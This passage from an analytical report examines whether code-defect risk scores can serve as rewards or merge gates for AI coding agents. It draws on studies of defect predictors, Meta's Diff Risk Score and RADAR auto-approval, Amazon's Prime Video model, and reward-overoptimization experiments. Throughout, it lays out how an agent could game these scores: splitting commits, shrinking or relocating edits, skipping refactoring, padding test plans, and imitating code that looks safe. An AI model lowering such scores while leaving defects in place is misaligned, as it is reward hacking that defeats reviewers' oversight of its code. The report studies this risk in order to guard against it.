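| Postgres database | 12 | 11.5% to 86.6% |

The ranges cover all seven classifiers and three explanation tools. The highest figure for any of the six datasets, 86.6%, came from a logistic regression after a change to a single feature. In a decision tree for the mobile apps, changing only NDEV, the number of developers who had worked on the files before, flipped 49.9% of the correct predictions. Changing the number of directories as well raised this to 58.4%, and also changing the number of files raised it to 62.4%.

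An agent gains only when a defective commit comes to look clean, but Awal and colleagues count flips in both directions together. Their Postgres test set had 1,524 clean commits and 520 defective ones. The logistic regression's accuracy (0.75) and F1 score (0.57, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) imply that it classified about 1,190 clean and 340 defective commits correctly. So even if all 340 flipped, about three quarters of the flips counted in the 86.6% made a clean commit look defective.

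They also ran the test with equal numbers of clean and defective commits, and the same arithmetic gives a more worrying result. Out of 100 commits of each kind, the model classified about 85 clean and 59 defective ones correctly, or 144 in all. About 86% of those predictions, or 124, flipped. At most 85 of the flips were on clean commits, so at least 39 of the 59 defective commits the model had caught now passed as clean.

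Awal and colleagues edited values in a table, so none of these altered commits exists, and they explicitly left the effect on source code out of their study. One of their mobile-app commits touches four files in one directory and adds 25 lines. In that dataset, one standard deviation is 14 directories, 72 files or 8,377 added lines. Subtracting a standard deviation from any of the commit's six metrics would make that metric negative, and they discarded such changes, so the attack could only increase this commit's metrics. Adding 14 to the directory count alone would describe a commit that changes four files in 15 directories, which is impossible.

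The agent also has little control over some of the metrics. To change NDEV, for example, it has to move its edit to a different file and still make the tests pass.

In another respect the test is too gentle, because a training run tries far more than one step up or down. Awal and colleagues compared their method with PermuteAttack, an existing genetic algorithm that searches over combinations of features and values. On all three defect datasets, PermuteAttack flipped at least 73% of the correct predictions of every classifier except AdaBoost, typically by changing three to seven features. It flipped at most 11.4% of AdaBoost's correct predictions, but that doesn't show that AdaBoost would be a robust choice for a reward, since the simpler attack, using SHAP's ranking, flipped between 54% and 77% of them on the same datasets.

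### How much the line count does by itself

*Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LApredict, which uses only the number of added lines, and compared it with far more complex models on 310,370 commits from six projects. LApredict had an average AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.707 for DeepJIT and 0.706 for CC2Vec, both neural networks, and 0.673 for a logistic regression on the traditional metrics. The neural networks beat LApredict on only two of the six projects.

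Similar AUCs don't prove that the neural networks had merely learned to measure size. But Zeng and colleagues also found that DeepJIT's public code replaced the contents of each changed file with the same fixed label, up to ten labels per commit. Apart from the commit message, the network could therefore learn only from the number of changed files. When they restored the actual code, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.772 on the Qt project and from 0.745 to 0.715 on OpenStack.

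This comes close to showing directly that a score supposedly based on the code's content can depend on the number of files changed. In the sales tax example, the public version of DeepJIT would receive the proper fix as four identical labels and the special case in the invoice file as one. The model could not detect from the shorter input that the fix was incomplete.

Newer text models have a clearer lead. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors on 27,319 commits from 21 Java projects. LApredict's AUC was 0.69, while JIT-Fine reached 0.78 using only the text of the commits. At the usual threshold of 0.5, LApredict caught 3% of the defective commits. On Qt, Shahini and colleagues found that LApredict caught 2.4% of the defective commits and that 96% of its predictions fell in the lower half of the scale.

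A merge gate at that threshold would block almost no changes. The score would still affect training if used as a reward, because each line the agent leaves out lowers the score slightly, and GRPO magnifies small differences between attempts.

A short patch can introduce a bug that the tests miss. *TraceJIT*, by Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, gives an example in which a commit changes `i--` to `i++`. Before the change, the function takes the input 4, subtracts one and squares the result, giving 9. Afterward, it adds one to get 5, which sends the program down a different branch that doubles the 5 and subtracts one, again giving 9. The only test uses the input 4, so it passes both times, even though the output for the input 5 changes from 16 to 11.

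A size-based score misses such a change, so Morita and colleagues propose metrics that count the lines the test suite starts or stops running after a commit. Adding these metrics improved the AUC by up to 5.9% on two Java projects. They would reveal the switch to the other branch, but not the missed call in the maintenance script, because no test runs that script.

### A fix and its reversal can look alike

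Models that take code as input could be harder to game than models that take metrics, because the code shows what a change does. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,432 single-function changes from 22 C and C++ projects and tested whether code models use that information.

To avoid the errors of SZZ, they took their defective examples from commits that developers had later reverted. They had GPT-4o classify each case three times and kept only those where all three answers attributed the revert to a defect. For the clean examples, they checked up to five later commits to the same function for words such as "revert" or "fix bug". Two of the researchers then audited 100 of the defective labels and judged 92 correct. The data is much cleaner than most defect data, but it leaves out bugs that span several functions.

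Nam and colleagues trained four code models and gave two of them distorted information about what had changed. The two were CodeBERT, a small model with 125 million parameters, and Qwen2.5, a general language model with 7 billion. Suppose a fix replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`, so that the program no longer crashes when `p` is empty. If the tags for added and deleted lines are switched, the same text describes a commit that removes the check and brings the crash back. If a model's prediction depends on what the change does, it should now be different.

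| Distortion | CodeBERT, F1 before and after | Qwen2.5, F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for added and deleted lines reversed | 0.395, 0.392 | 0.354, 0.341 |
| Old and new function swapped half the time | 0.352, 0.354 | 0.338, 0.339 |
| Blocks of added and deleted lines swapped half the time | 0.397, 0.395 | 0.350, 0.350 |
| Change markers put on random lines | 0.352, 0.353 | 0.342, 0.333 |

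Only Qwen2.5's drop with reversed tags was statistically significant. The first two rows are better evidence than the last two because the models were trained on correct data and tested on distorted data. For the last two, Nam and colleagues also distorted the training data, so the models could have learned to ignore the markers.

But all the scores are poor. Calling every change defective would give an F1 of about 0.38. CodeBERT's best score was barely above that, and Qwen2.5 scored below it. A model this weak has little room to get worse when its input is scrambled. Nam and colleagues reply that even a weak model should get worse if the logic it relies on is reversed.

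The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the changes without depending on a threshold, also supports their conclusion. A random ranking would get about 0.24. CodeBERT got 0.335, so it had learned something useful for ranking them, but it got the same score with the tags reversed. Practically none of what it had learned depended on which lines the commit added and which it removed.

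CodeBERT also got 0.309 when it received only the finished function, with no sign of what had changed, which preserved about three quarters of its advantage over a random ranking. Its predictions may therefore depend largely on which function somebody edited. If so, an agent could lower its risk score by editing a different function, just as it could improve its history metrics by editing a different file.

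If these results carried over to a reward, an agent would earn about as much for removing a null check as for adding one. This would hold only on average, because F1 and the area under the curve summarize the whole test set. The scores of individual changes could have moved in both directions and canceled out.

### Imitating the look of a safe commit

If a score depends on how code looks, an agent could learn to write code that looks low-risk. It might add null checks for pointers that are never null, or choose variable names and comments that are common in clean commits. It might also describe a risky scheduler rewrite in the wording of routine maintenance. Some of this would be harmless or even useful, since a null check sometimes prevents a crash, but the agent would get the same credit for checks that do nothing.

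The results from Nam and colleagues make it plausible that imitation would work, but they don't show that it would. Their distortions keep the words and change the meaning, and the predictions stay about as good as before. For imitation to work, the agent would have to lower the score by changing the words while keeping the meaning. A predictor that is insensitive to the first kind of change could also be insensitive to the second. For instance, if its score depended mostly on which function the agent edited, tidier comments might make no difference.

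Closer evidence comes from attacks on neural models of code built for other tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and recognizing a program's author. Awal and colleagues cite a series of these attacks, many of which rename variables, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged. In one of the studies they cite, adversarial rewriting reduced the performance of three code models, including CodeBERT, by 5% to 10% on average. So surface changes can alter what these models predict, but a drop of that size suggests that most predictions stay the same.

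There is less evidence about commit messages, which the models in *ReDef* never received. Zeng and colleagues estimated how much each word in a message contributed to DeepJIT's prediction, and in one commit the word "fixes" pushed the prediction toward defective. In Qt, "task-number", a tag that precedes an issue's ID, had the 18th-largest influence of any word. An agent might get a lower score by leaving out the issue number, which would make the project's history harder to follow.

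But "fix" ranked only 443rd and "bug" 532nd, so rewording an ordinary bug fix might achieve little. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test this directly by deleting the words and scoring the commits again. Predictors that use the FIX metric are different, because removing the keyword changes their input by definition.

CodeBERT and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 are also far weaker than the models a company could use for a risk score at the end of 2026, and Nam and colleagues recommend testing larger ones. A strong model may well distinguish a fix from its reversal, which would remove the weakness they found. It might still give lower risk scores to commits that resemble the clean ones in its training data, because training on past commits rewards this.

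### Refactoring gets blamed for old bugs

An agent can also learn bad habits from errors in the labels. Niu and colleagues looked for label errors caused by refactoring in the Java commits on which they tested LApredict. People had marked by hand which lines in each bug-fixing commit fixed the bug, so that part of the labeling is reliable. The dataset's creators then traced those lines back through the version history, as SZZ does. Niu and colleagues found that 1,676 of the 12,594 supposedly bug-inducing lines, or 13%, came from pure refactoring or from edits that a refactoring made necessary.

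In the Apache Ivy project, for example, a commit moved a buggy line from one file to another, and the version history then wrongly showed the move as the origin of the bug. Correcting such errors removed the bug-introducing label from 145 commits and added it to 210 others.

The metrics cause a related problem even when the labels are right. Niu and colleagues describe a commit that adds 20 lines and removes 20 across nine files. The changes only add modifiers to declarations, which shouldn't introduce a bug, but a logistic regression on the fourteen standard metrics flagged the commit as bug-inducing, presumably because it touches so many files.

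An agent rewarded for a low score would learn to skip this kind of cleanup. Skipping it would have improved the example patch, where the rename caused the crash. Across a whole project, the effect could be considerable, since 41% of the commits that Niu and colleagues studied contained some refactoring. The harm would mostly come in later tasks, when other people have to work with the untidied code.

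Correcting the labels raised the F1 of JIT-Fine's text model from 0.193 to 0.265 but hardly changed most of the models that use only metrics. Niu and colleagues also added a filter that marks a commit as clean if it contains only refactoring and the edits that follow from it.

If that filter were part of a reward, the agent could split its patch by concern, so that one commit contains only the renamed function and the updated calls. A Python version of the filter would mark this commit as clean, but the call the agent missed would still crash the maintenance script. Niu and colleagues say that refactoring is safe only if the developer completes it, but the filter can't detect a missing edit. They also cite two earlier studies in which commits with refactoring were more likely to introduce bugs.

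### A well-calibrated score can be easy to game

Shahini and colleagues corrected most of DeepJIT's large calibration error with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that maps the model's raw outputs to the defect rates observed in a separate set of commits. This cut the average error to about 2 points on both Qt and OpenStack. Temperature scaling, which only divides the raw outputs by a constant, made the error slightly worse. Nearly all of DeepJIT's predictions were too high, and dividing by a constant mainly moves predictions toward or away from 50% rather than lowering them all.

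Platt scaling does nothing to prevent gaming. It preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n selection picks the same patch. In training, it changes how much reward the agent gains for a given reduction in risk, but the agent still gets that reduction through the same tricks. It also doesn't make the score valid for pieces that an agent cuts out of a larger change, because it fits the scores to defect rates from ordinary commits.

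CodeBERT4JIT, the third predictor that Shahini and colleagues tested, placed almost all commits in the lowest range of risk and missed about 80% of the defective ones. With its score as the reward, eight attempts at the same task might all score close to zero, and GRPO would magnify differences too small to be meaningful.

### Which exploits would probably work

Making commits shorter is the best-supported way to game the score. An agent controls the length of its commits almost completely, and one of the predictors that performed well uses only the number of added lines. Morita and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the predictive power of commit-level models to size. If several predictors rely on size, a team can't assume that one will catch a short but dangerous patch that another misses.

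Touching fewer files would probably also lower the score, both for models that use the standard metrics and for DeepJIT as its developers released it. Leaving out refactoring would often lower it too, because the commit would be smaller and less spread out. Moving an edit to a file with a different history might have a large effect in some models, given NDEV's effect on the decision tree. It is an open question how often an agent could find another file in which the fix still passes the tests.

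The idea that imitating safe-looking code would lower the risk score is still a conjecture, although a reasonable one. Careful wording of commit messages should be enough to game the FIX metric but may have little effect on a neural network's score.

An exploit has to lower the score without removing the defects. Splitting a finished change leaves the final code identical, so no experiment is needed to show that the defects remain. For a fix squeezed into one file or a cleanup left undone, someone would have to build both versions and count the defects that turn up later, because editing a table of metrics can't show how many defects the code has.

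## Risk scores in use at Meta and Amazon

Meta has used risk scores on its developers' code for several years. A diff (Meta's word for a proposed commit) with a high score may have to wait or get an extra reviewer, so the developer has a reason to lower the score. These developers revise real code, unlike the researchers who edited tables of metrics. But most of the evidence comes from people who also want their code to work, whereas an agent in training is optimized only for its reward.

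### How the Diff Risk Score works

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident, a serious fault that reaches users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions, the best of which was built from CodeLlama, an openly available language model for code. The team trained the model further on Meta's code and past diffs, then fine-tuned it on diffs with known outcomes. Each example contained the diff's title, its test plan (the author's account of how they checked the change) and the changed code, followed by a 1 if the diff had caused an incident or a 0 if it hadn't. To score a new diff, the system gives the model the diff's title, test plan and changed code, then uses the probabilities the model assigns to 1 and 0 as the next token.

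The labels are better than those from SZZ because Meta's experts trace each incident to whatever triggered it. The test data covered about 181,000 diffs from one part of the company, and 305 of them had caused incidents. Abreu and colleagues ranked the diffs by risk and counted how many incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest diffs.

| Share of diffs held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the fine-tuned language model |
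|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The logistic regression, which was in production at the time, used about a dozen metrics, many of them similar to the standard fourteen, along with whether the changed files had been involved in earlier incidents. The language model did clearly better when Meta held back few diffs, but its advantage nearly disappeared when Meta held back 50% of them.

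Even the diffs scored as riskiest are usually harmless. The top 5% is about 9,050 diffs, and they caused 26.2% of the incidents, or 80, so fewer than one in a hundred of them caused an incident. This many false alarms would do more harm in a reward than in a gate.

The raw probabilities are probably also much too high, because Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data to raise the share of diffs that had caused incidents from 0.23% to one in six. This doesn't affect Meta's thresholds, which are percentiles, but it would distort a reward that adds up risks.

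Meta's review tool shows authors how to reduce the risk of a flagged diff. A screenshot in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows three recommendations for one diff: a more comprehensive test plan, because the current one is only two characters long; smaller incremental changes, because the line count is high; and approval from two reviewers. The advice is sensible, but an author can write a longer test plan without running more tests, and can meet the size recommendation by splitting the same code across several diffs.

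The tool can also highlight the parts of a diff that the language model gives the most weight. Liu and colleagues highlighted two blocks of code per diff, about a quarter of the changed lines, and in 53.85% of cases the blocks included a line that had caused the outage. Nearly all their percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of only 26 diffs. The highlighting doesn't distinguish code that raised the score from code that lowered it. An agent that kept editing the highlighted lines until the score fell could easily leave the fault in place.

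### When more testing raises the score

Meta rejected a risk model because of the behavior it would have encouraged. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes a logistic regression in which more reviewers and higher test coverage were associated with higher risk. The paper attributes this to experienced engineers recognizing dangerous code and giving it extra testing and review, though some of it fails anyway. The model does not measure the engineers' judgment, so it associates the precautions with the danger.

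Mockus and colleagues decided they couldn't deploy a model that seemed to imply that developers should test and review less. Many of the metrics were strongly correlated, so the team could swap some for others, with little loss of accuracy, to get a set that implied reasonable advice.

Anyone designing a reward could make the same check, but it only finds coefficients that look wrong. In the same model, longer test plans were associated with lower risk, and so were diffs in which every file was less than three months old. Neither association looks suspicious, but an agent could exploit both by padding its test plan and putting its code in new files.

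The scores seem to have worked well for gating human developers' diffs. Meta used to freeze much of its code over the winter holidays, when an outage would do the most harm. In the winter 2023 freeze, it used the risk model to hold back only 16% of diffs, and developers landed (merged) about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more diffs landed and there were 52% fewer incidents. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. Developers could also wait for the freeze to end, so they had less reason to rework a diff to lower its score.

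### A trial in which the scores fell

The best evidence on how authors respond to risk scores comes from a randomized trial at Meta. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested Risky Diff Reviewer on 15,794 diffs with risk scores in the top 5%. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, the system assigned an additional reviewer, and warned authors who tried to land the diff without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

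Over five weeks, authors in the treated group abandoned 13.09% more diffs than those in the control group, and 9.56% more diffs ended below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments, and authors published 4.89% more versions of their diffs. The time from publishing a diff to landing it was only 0.45% longer.

These results could mean that the code got safer. A reviewer who knows the files may point out a problem, the author fixes it, and the score falls because the new version is less dangerous. Some authors may find out that their change was a bad idea and drop it. The additional comments and versions fit this explanation.

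The trial's results could also mean that diff authors mainly lowered the score. According to Paraspatki and colleagues, getting below the threshold unblocks a diff and spares its author the additional reviewer. An author could lower the score by expanding the test plan or moving half the code to another diff. Even the abandoned diffs are ambiguous, because an author might abandon a large diff and resubmit it as three small ones. If each small diff scored below the top 5%, none of them would enter the trial, and the data would show only that the author had given up a risky change.

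Chance could also explain part of the result. Diffs entered the trial because their scores were high, and some of those scores were high partly through noise, so almost any edit would tend to lower them. Random assignment makes such scores equally likely in both groups at the start, but the treated diffs went through more versions, which gave their scores more opportunities to fall.

A second trial, on 5,372 diffs from the top 2.5%, compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. With the new method, the recommended reviewers commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more diffs, but the share of diffs ending below the threshold didn't change detectably. This is weak evidence that reviewers' expertise wasn't the main reason scores fell in the first trial, because if it were, better-matched reviewers might have lowered them further. The second trial was only a third as large, though, and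 may have missed a modest effect.

Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the lower score is a model output and not an observed outcome, and they didn't measure incidents. Even if they had, the trial might have been too small to show a difference. If about 0.9% of top-scoring diffs cause an incident, as in the data from Abreu and colleagues, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, enough to reliably detect only a drop of about 40% or more. A trial that ran for a year at the same rate could detect a drop of about 15%.

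Meta could test whether revisions remove real defects or only lower the score by comparing diffs that dropped just below the top 5% after revision with diffs that scored just below it from the start. If the revisions removed defects, both groups should cause incidents at about the same rate. If the revisions only lowered the score, the revised diffs should still cause incidents about as often as the top 5%. In the data from Abreu and colleagues, the incident rate was 0.88% for the top 5% and 0.54% for the next 5%, so about 10,000 diffs in each group would be enough to tell the two possibilities apart.

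Meta would also have to follow the abandoned diffs. It could look for later diffs in which the same author changed the same code, and count any incidents those diffs caused against the original task. Otherwise, splitting a risky diff would look like a success for the procedure.

### Letting AI-written changes land without review

Since that trial, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) has described RADAR, a system in which a low score brings a larger benefit. RADAR approves some diffs with no human review. Meta built it because its developers were producing code faster than colleagues could review it. The number of diffs per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase.

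A diff written by an AI agent has to pass several checks to be approved. Simple rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by US financial-reporting law, and diffs from sources that Meta hasn't approved. The Diff Risk Score must then be low enough. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must place every change, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, in a category considered safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests. An approved diff lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

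Meta writes the risk thresholds as percentiles, so P20 admits the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores. The default is P5 for human authors, whose diffs go through a separate version of the process, and a looser P20 for AI agents. Many of the AI-written diffs come from RACER, a Meta tool whose agents follow "runbooks", prepared prompts for particular jobs such as fixing broken tests. Runbooks with a good safety record get a threshold of P50. One part of the company has relaxed the threshold for AI agents so far that the score hardly filters their diffs, and relies on the language model's review instead.

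RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs at Meta and landed 331,720. The diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the incident rate.

These ratios don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles less risky diffs. In an earlier test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of the diffs with the lowest risk scores caused only 11.5% of the incidents. If RADAR landed all of those and people reviewed the rest, RADAR's diffs would cause incidents at about one eighth the rate of the others, even if neither kind of review ever caught a bug. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favors changes that don't affect what the program does, which could plausibly account for the rest of the difference. The diffs it rejects go to human reviewers, which makes the comparison group even riskier.

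Adams and colleagues say that their comparison isn't causal. They also report that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any. This is better evidence about what was lost by skipping human review, though it depends on hindsight. A firmer answer would require sending a random share of the eligible diffs to human reviewers.

The gap between the revert ratio and the incident ratio suggests that RADAR's filters are much better at avoiding incidents than ordinary mistakes, though reverts are only a rough measure of defects. An agent rewarded for writing diffs like those RADAR approves might rarely cause an outage but still write plenty of buggy code.

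### Track records and daily limits

Adams and colleagues don't say that any agent trains on the Diff Risk Score or on RADAR's decisions. RACER's agents retry when builds, tests or code analysis fail, and they respond to reviewers' comments. But the people who write the runbooks have a reason to get their diffs approved. Someone who kept adjusting a prompt until more diffs landed would be optimizing against the score, though much more slowly than a training run would.

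Several of RADAR's rules would limit the damage. To land diffs automatically, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, have low rates of reverts and human rejections, and have enough landed diffs for its record to be meaningful. Because these rules are based on outcomes, a runbook that had learned to get low scores for bad code would become ineligible once that code caused an incident.

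The ban on incidents also discourages splitting, because an outage caused by a faulty change still counts as one outage if the change is divided into eight diffs. The revert rate is easier to lower by splitting, since one revert among eight diffs is a lower rate than one revert of a single diff.

Sixty days is short compared with the delays Cabral and colleagues measured, since the median delay for a project could exceed a year. A runbook can also have a clean record by luck. At the average incident rate in Meta's test data, about 0.17%, a runbook that landed 600 diffs would have roughly a one-in-three chance of causing no incident.

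The record belongs to the runbook, not to the kind of change it makes. Adams and colleagues note that RADAR could block one runbook because of its reverts while letting another that makes identical changes continue. Someone whose runbook was blocked could therefore copy it under a new name, although the copy would first have to build up its own record. Meta can also ban particular runbooks permanently, but a ban on the old name might not cover the copy.

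Daily limits restrict how much bad code can land before anyone notices. They also make it less attractive to split a task into several diffs, since each diff counts toward the limit. The limits range from 10 to 2,000 diffs a day per runbook. A runbook that split each task into eight diffs could finish only one task a day under a limit of 10. A limit of 2,000 would hardly matter, because all of RACER's runbooks together landed about 3,000 diffs a week.

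In the earlier example, an agent lowered its risk score by correcting a comment in an old file. Adding a harmless edit like this can improve an averaged metric, but it doesn't help with RADAR's language model reviewer, because every change in the diff has to be safe. To get past the reviewer, an agent would have to make the dangerous change itself look safe.

### Agents that reduce risk

In August 2025, Meta said it wanted AI agents to "proactively generate risk-mitigating changes", both to diffs awaiting approval and to code already in use. The risk score would then help determine what code the agents write, as well as which diffs need attention.

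The closest published follow-up is RACER (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring). Its agents remove unused code, simplify complicated functions and write tests, and 59% of its diffs land without human revisions. This work resembles the part of the plan about existing code. As of early December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have described an agent that revises flagged diffs to make them safer.

An agent revising a code change to lower its risk score might add a switch that lets engineers turn off a new feature if something goes wrong. Such a switch offers real protection, and code authors in the Risky Diff Reviewer trial could resolve a warning by adding one. But if the agent stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold, it could just as well rewrite the change's title or leave out a necessary file.

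### A predictor that uses only the change itself

Amazon's Prime Video has developed a risk score whose inputs are almost all under the developer's control. The streaming service currently blocks all code changes during major live events and wants to let the safer ones through. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 28 features, which cover only the change and the code in it. The model leaves out the developer's experience and the project's history, partly for privacy and partly so that it would work on new projects.

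They tested the model on 2,980 commits, of which 149 had caused incidents. With all the features, it reached an F1 score of 0.846. They also tried each group of features separately.

| Features | Examples | F1 with this group alone | How an author could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code structure | nesting depth, number of functions, comment lines | 0.809 | divide up functions, add comments, edit a simpler file |
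| Style and purpose | spacing, import order, names, type of change | 0.743 | run a formatter, reword the commit message |
| Size of the change | lines added and deleted, files changed | 0.565 | split the commit |

Leaving out the size features didn't hurt the model (its F1 was 0.848), whereas the predictors in the earlier experiments relied heavily on size. So an agent might gain little by splitting commits to lower this score. But style features such as spacing and import order are even easier to change than size, because an agent can correct them in seconds with a formatter. Untidy code is probably a sign that somebody was in a hurry, and is unlikely to cause an outage itself.

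Structure is harder to control, because an agent inherits much of it from the files it has to edit. However, Kurup and colleagues average structural measures such as complexity over all the files in a commit. If an agent has to edit a file with a complexity of 30, it can lower the average from 30 to 16 by also making a trivial edit to a file with a complexity of 2. They don't report how the risk score responds to each feature, so it isn't certain that a lower average would reduce the score.

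The high F1 deserves some caution. A logistic regression on the same data reached only 0.145, barely better than the 0.095 from calling every commit risky. The better model may have found complicated patterns that the regression missed, but it may also have learned to recognize particular projects or groups of related commits. The 149 risky commits apparently came from about 100 code reviews, and Kurup and colleagues divided the data at random instead of by date, so commits from the same review could have ended up in both the training and test data.

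Kurup and colleagues expect their features to work for AI-written code too, because the features describe the change regardless of who wrote it. But the model learned how tidiness relates to risk from other authors' commits, and an agent that runs a formatter before every commit will produce tidy code whether or not its logic is sound. Prime Video plans to test the model during live events without acting on its predictions. If authors don't see the scores during that test, it will measure how well the model predicts incidents when nobody is trying to lower the scores.

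## What reward-model experiments in language models show

Meta's trial measured how much authors lowered their risk scores, but not whether their code then caused fewer incidents. Experiments on language models have measured both the score and the outcome. They treat one model's judgments as the truth, train a second model to imitate them, and use the second model's scores as the reward. These experiments use written answers instead of commits, but they are the most direct measurements of overoptimization available.

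### A gold model in place of human judges

A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences shows people two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and fits a reward model to their choices. Checking whether the chatbot really improves would require asking people throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by taking an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treating its score as the truth.

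Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from the initial policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

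One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" has the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred answers, a description of a tornado has the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score is −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score is about potholes and has a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and a clear trend appears only in the average over many prompts.

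### How far selection moves the policy

To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues measured how far each optimized policy had moved from the initial one, using the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, they calculated it from the number of attempts:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all the answers the policy might give by their proxy scores, with u as an answer's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at u. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Since the average of ln u is −1/n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is 4.1589 − 0.9844, or 3.17 nats.

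Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and is not always exact. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. With 64 attempts, this means every answer must have a probability far below 1 in 4,000. A coding agent fixing a simple bug may well write the same one-line patch in half of its attempts, and the formula would then overstate how much selection changes its commits.

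### A curve with a peak

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises and then falls as optimization continues, while the proxy score keeps rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score, α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the selection of noise along with quality. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because an optimized policy writes answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

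The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n selection. These values are illustrative.

| Attempts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
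|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Picking the best of eight attempts gives four fifths of the greatest possible gain. The gain peaks at 147 attempts, and going on to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. The decline is slow because doubling the number of attempts adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the original model. If risk scores behave even roughly the same way, a team that picks the patch with the lowest risk score out of eight is unlikely to overoptimize much.

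Reinforcement learning can produce much more divergence than best-of-n. In the experiments, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty on it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.09 when divergence reaches 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at 55. The same number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods, though, because reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it again.

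Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

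The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are limited evidence.

Earlier researchers found no simple law for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reachable by optimizing against a proxy grew with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, although ln M explained almost as much, 99.0%.

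Both versions imply that returns from extra labels diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical model, that the divergence a team can usefully allow grows with ln M. Ten times the data would then justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They tested this with best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

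### What later experiments confirmed and revised

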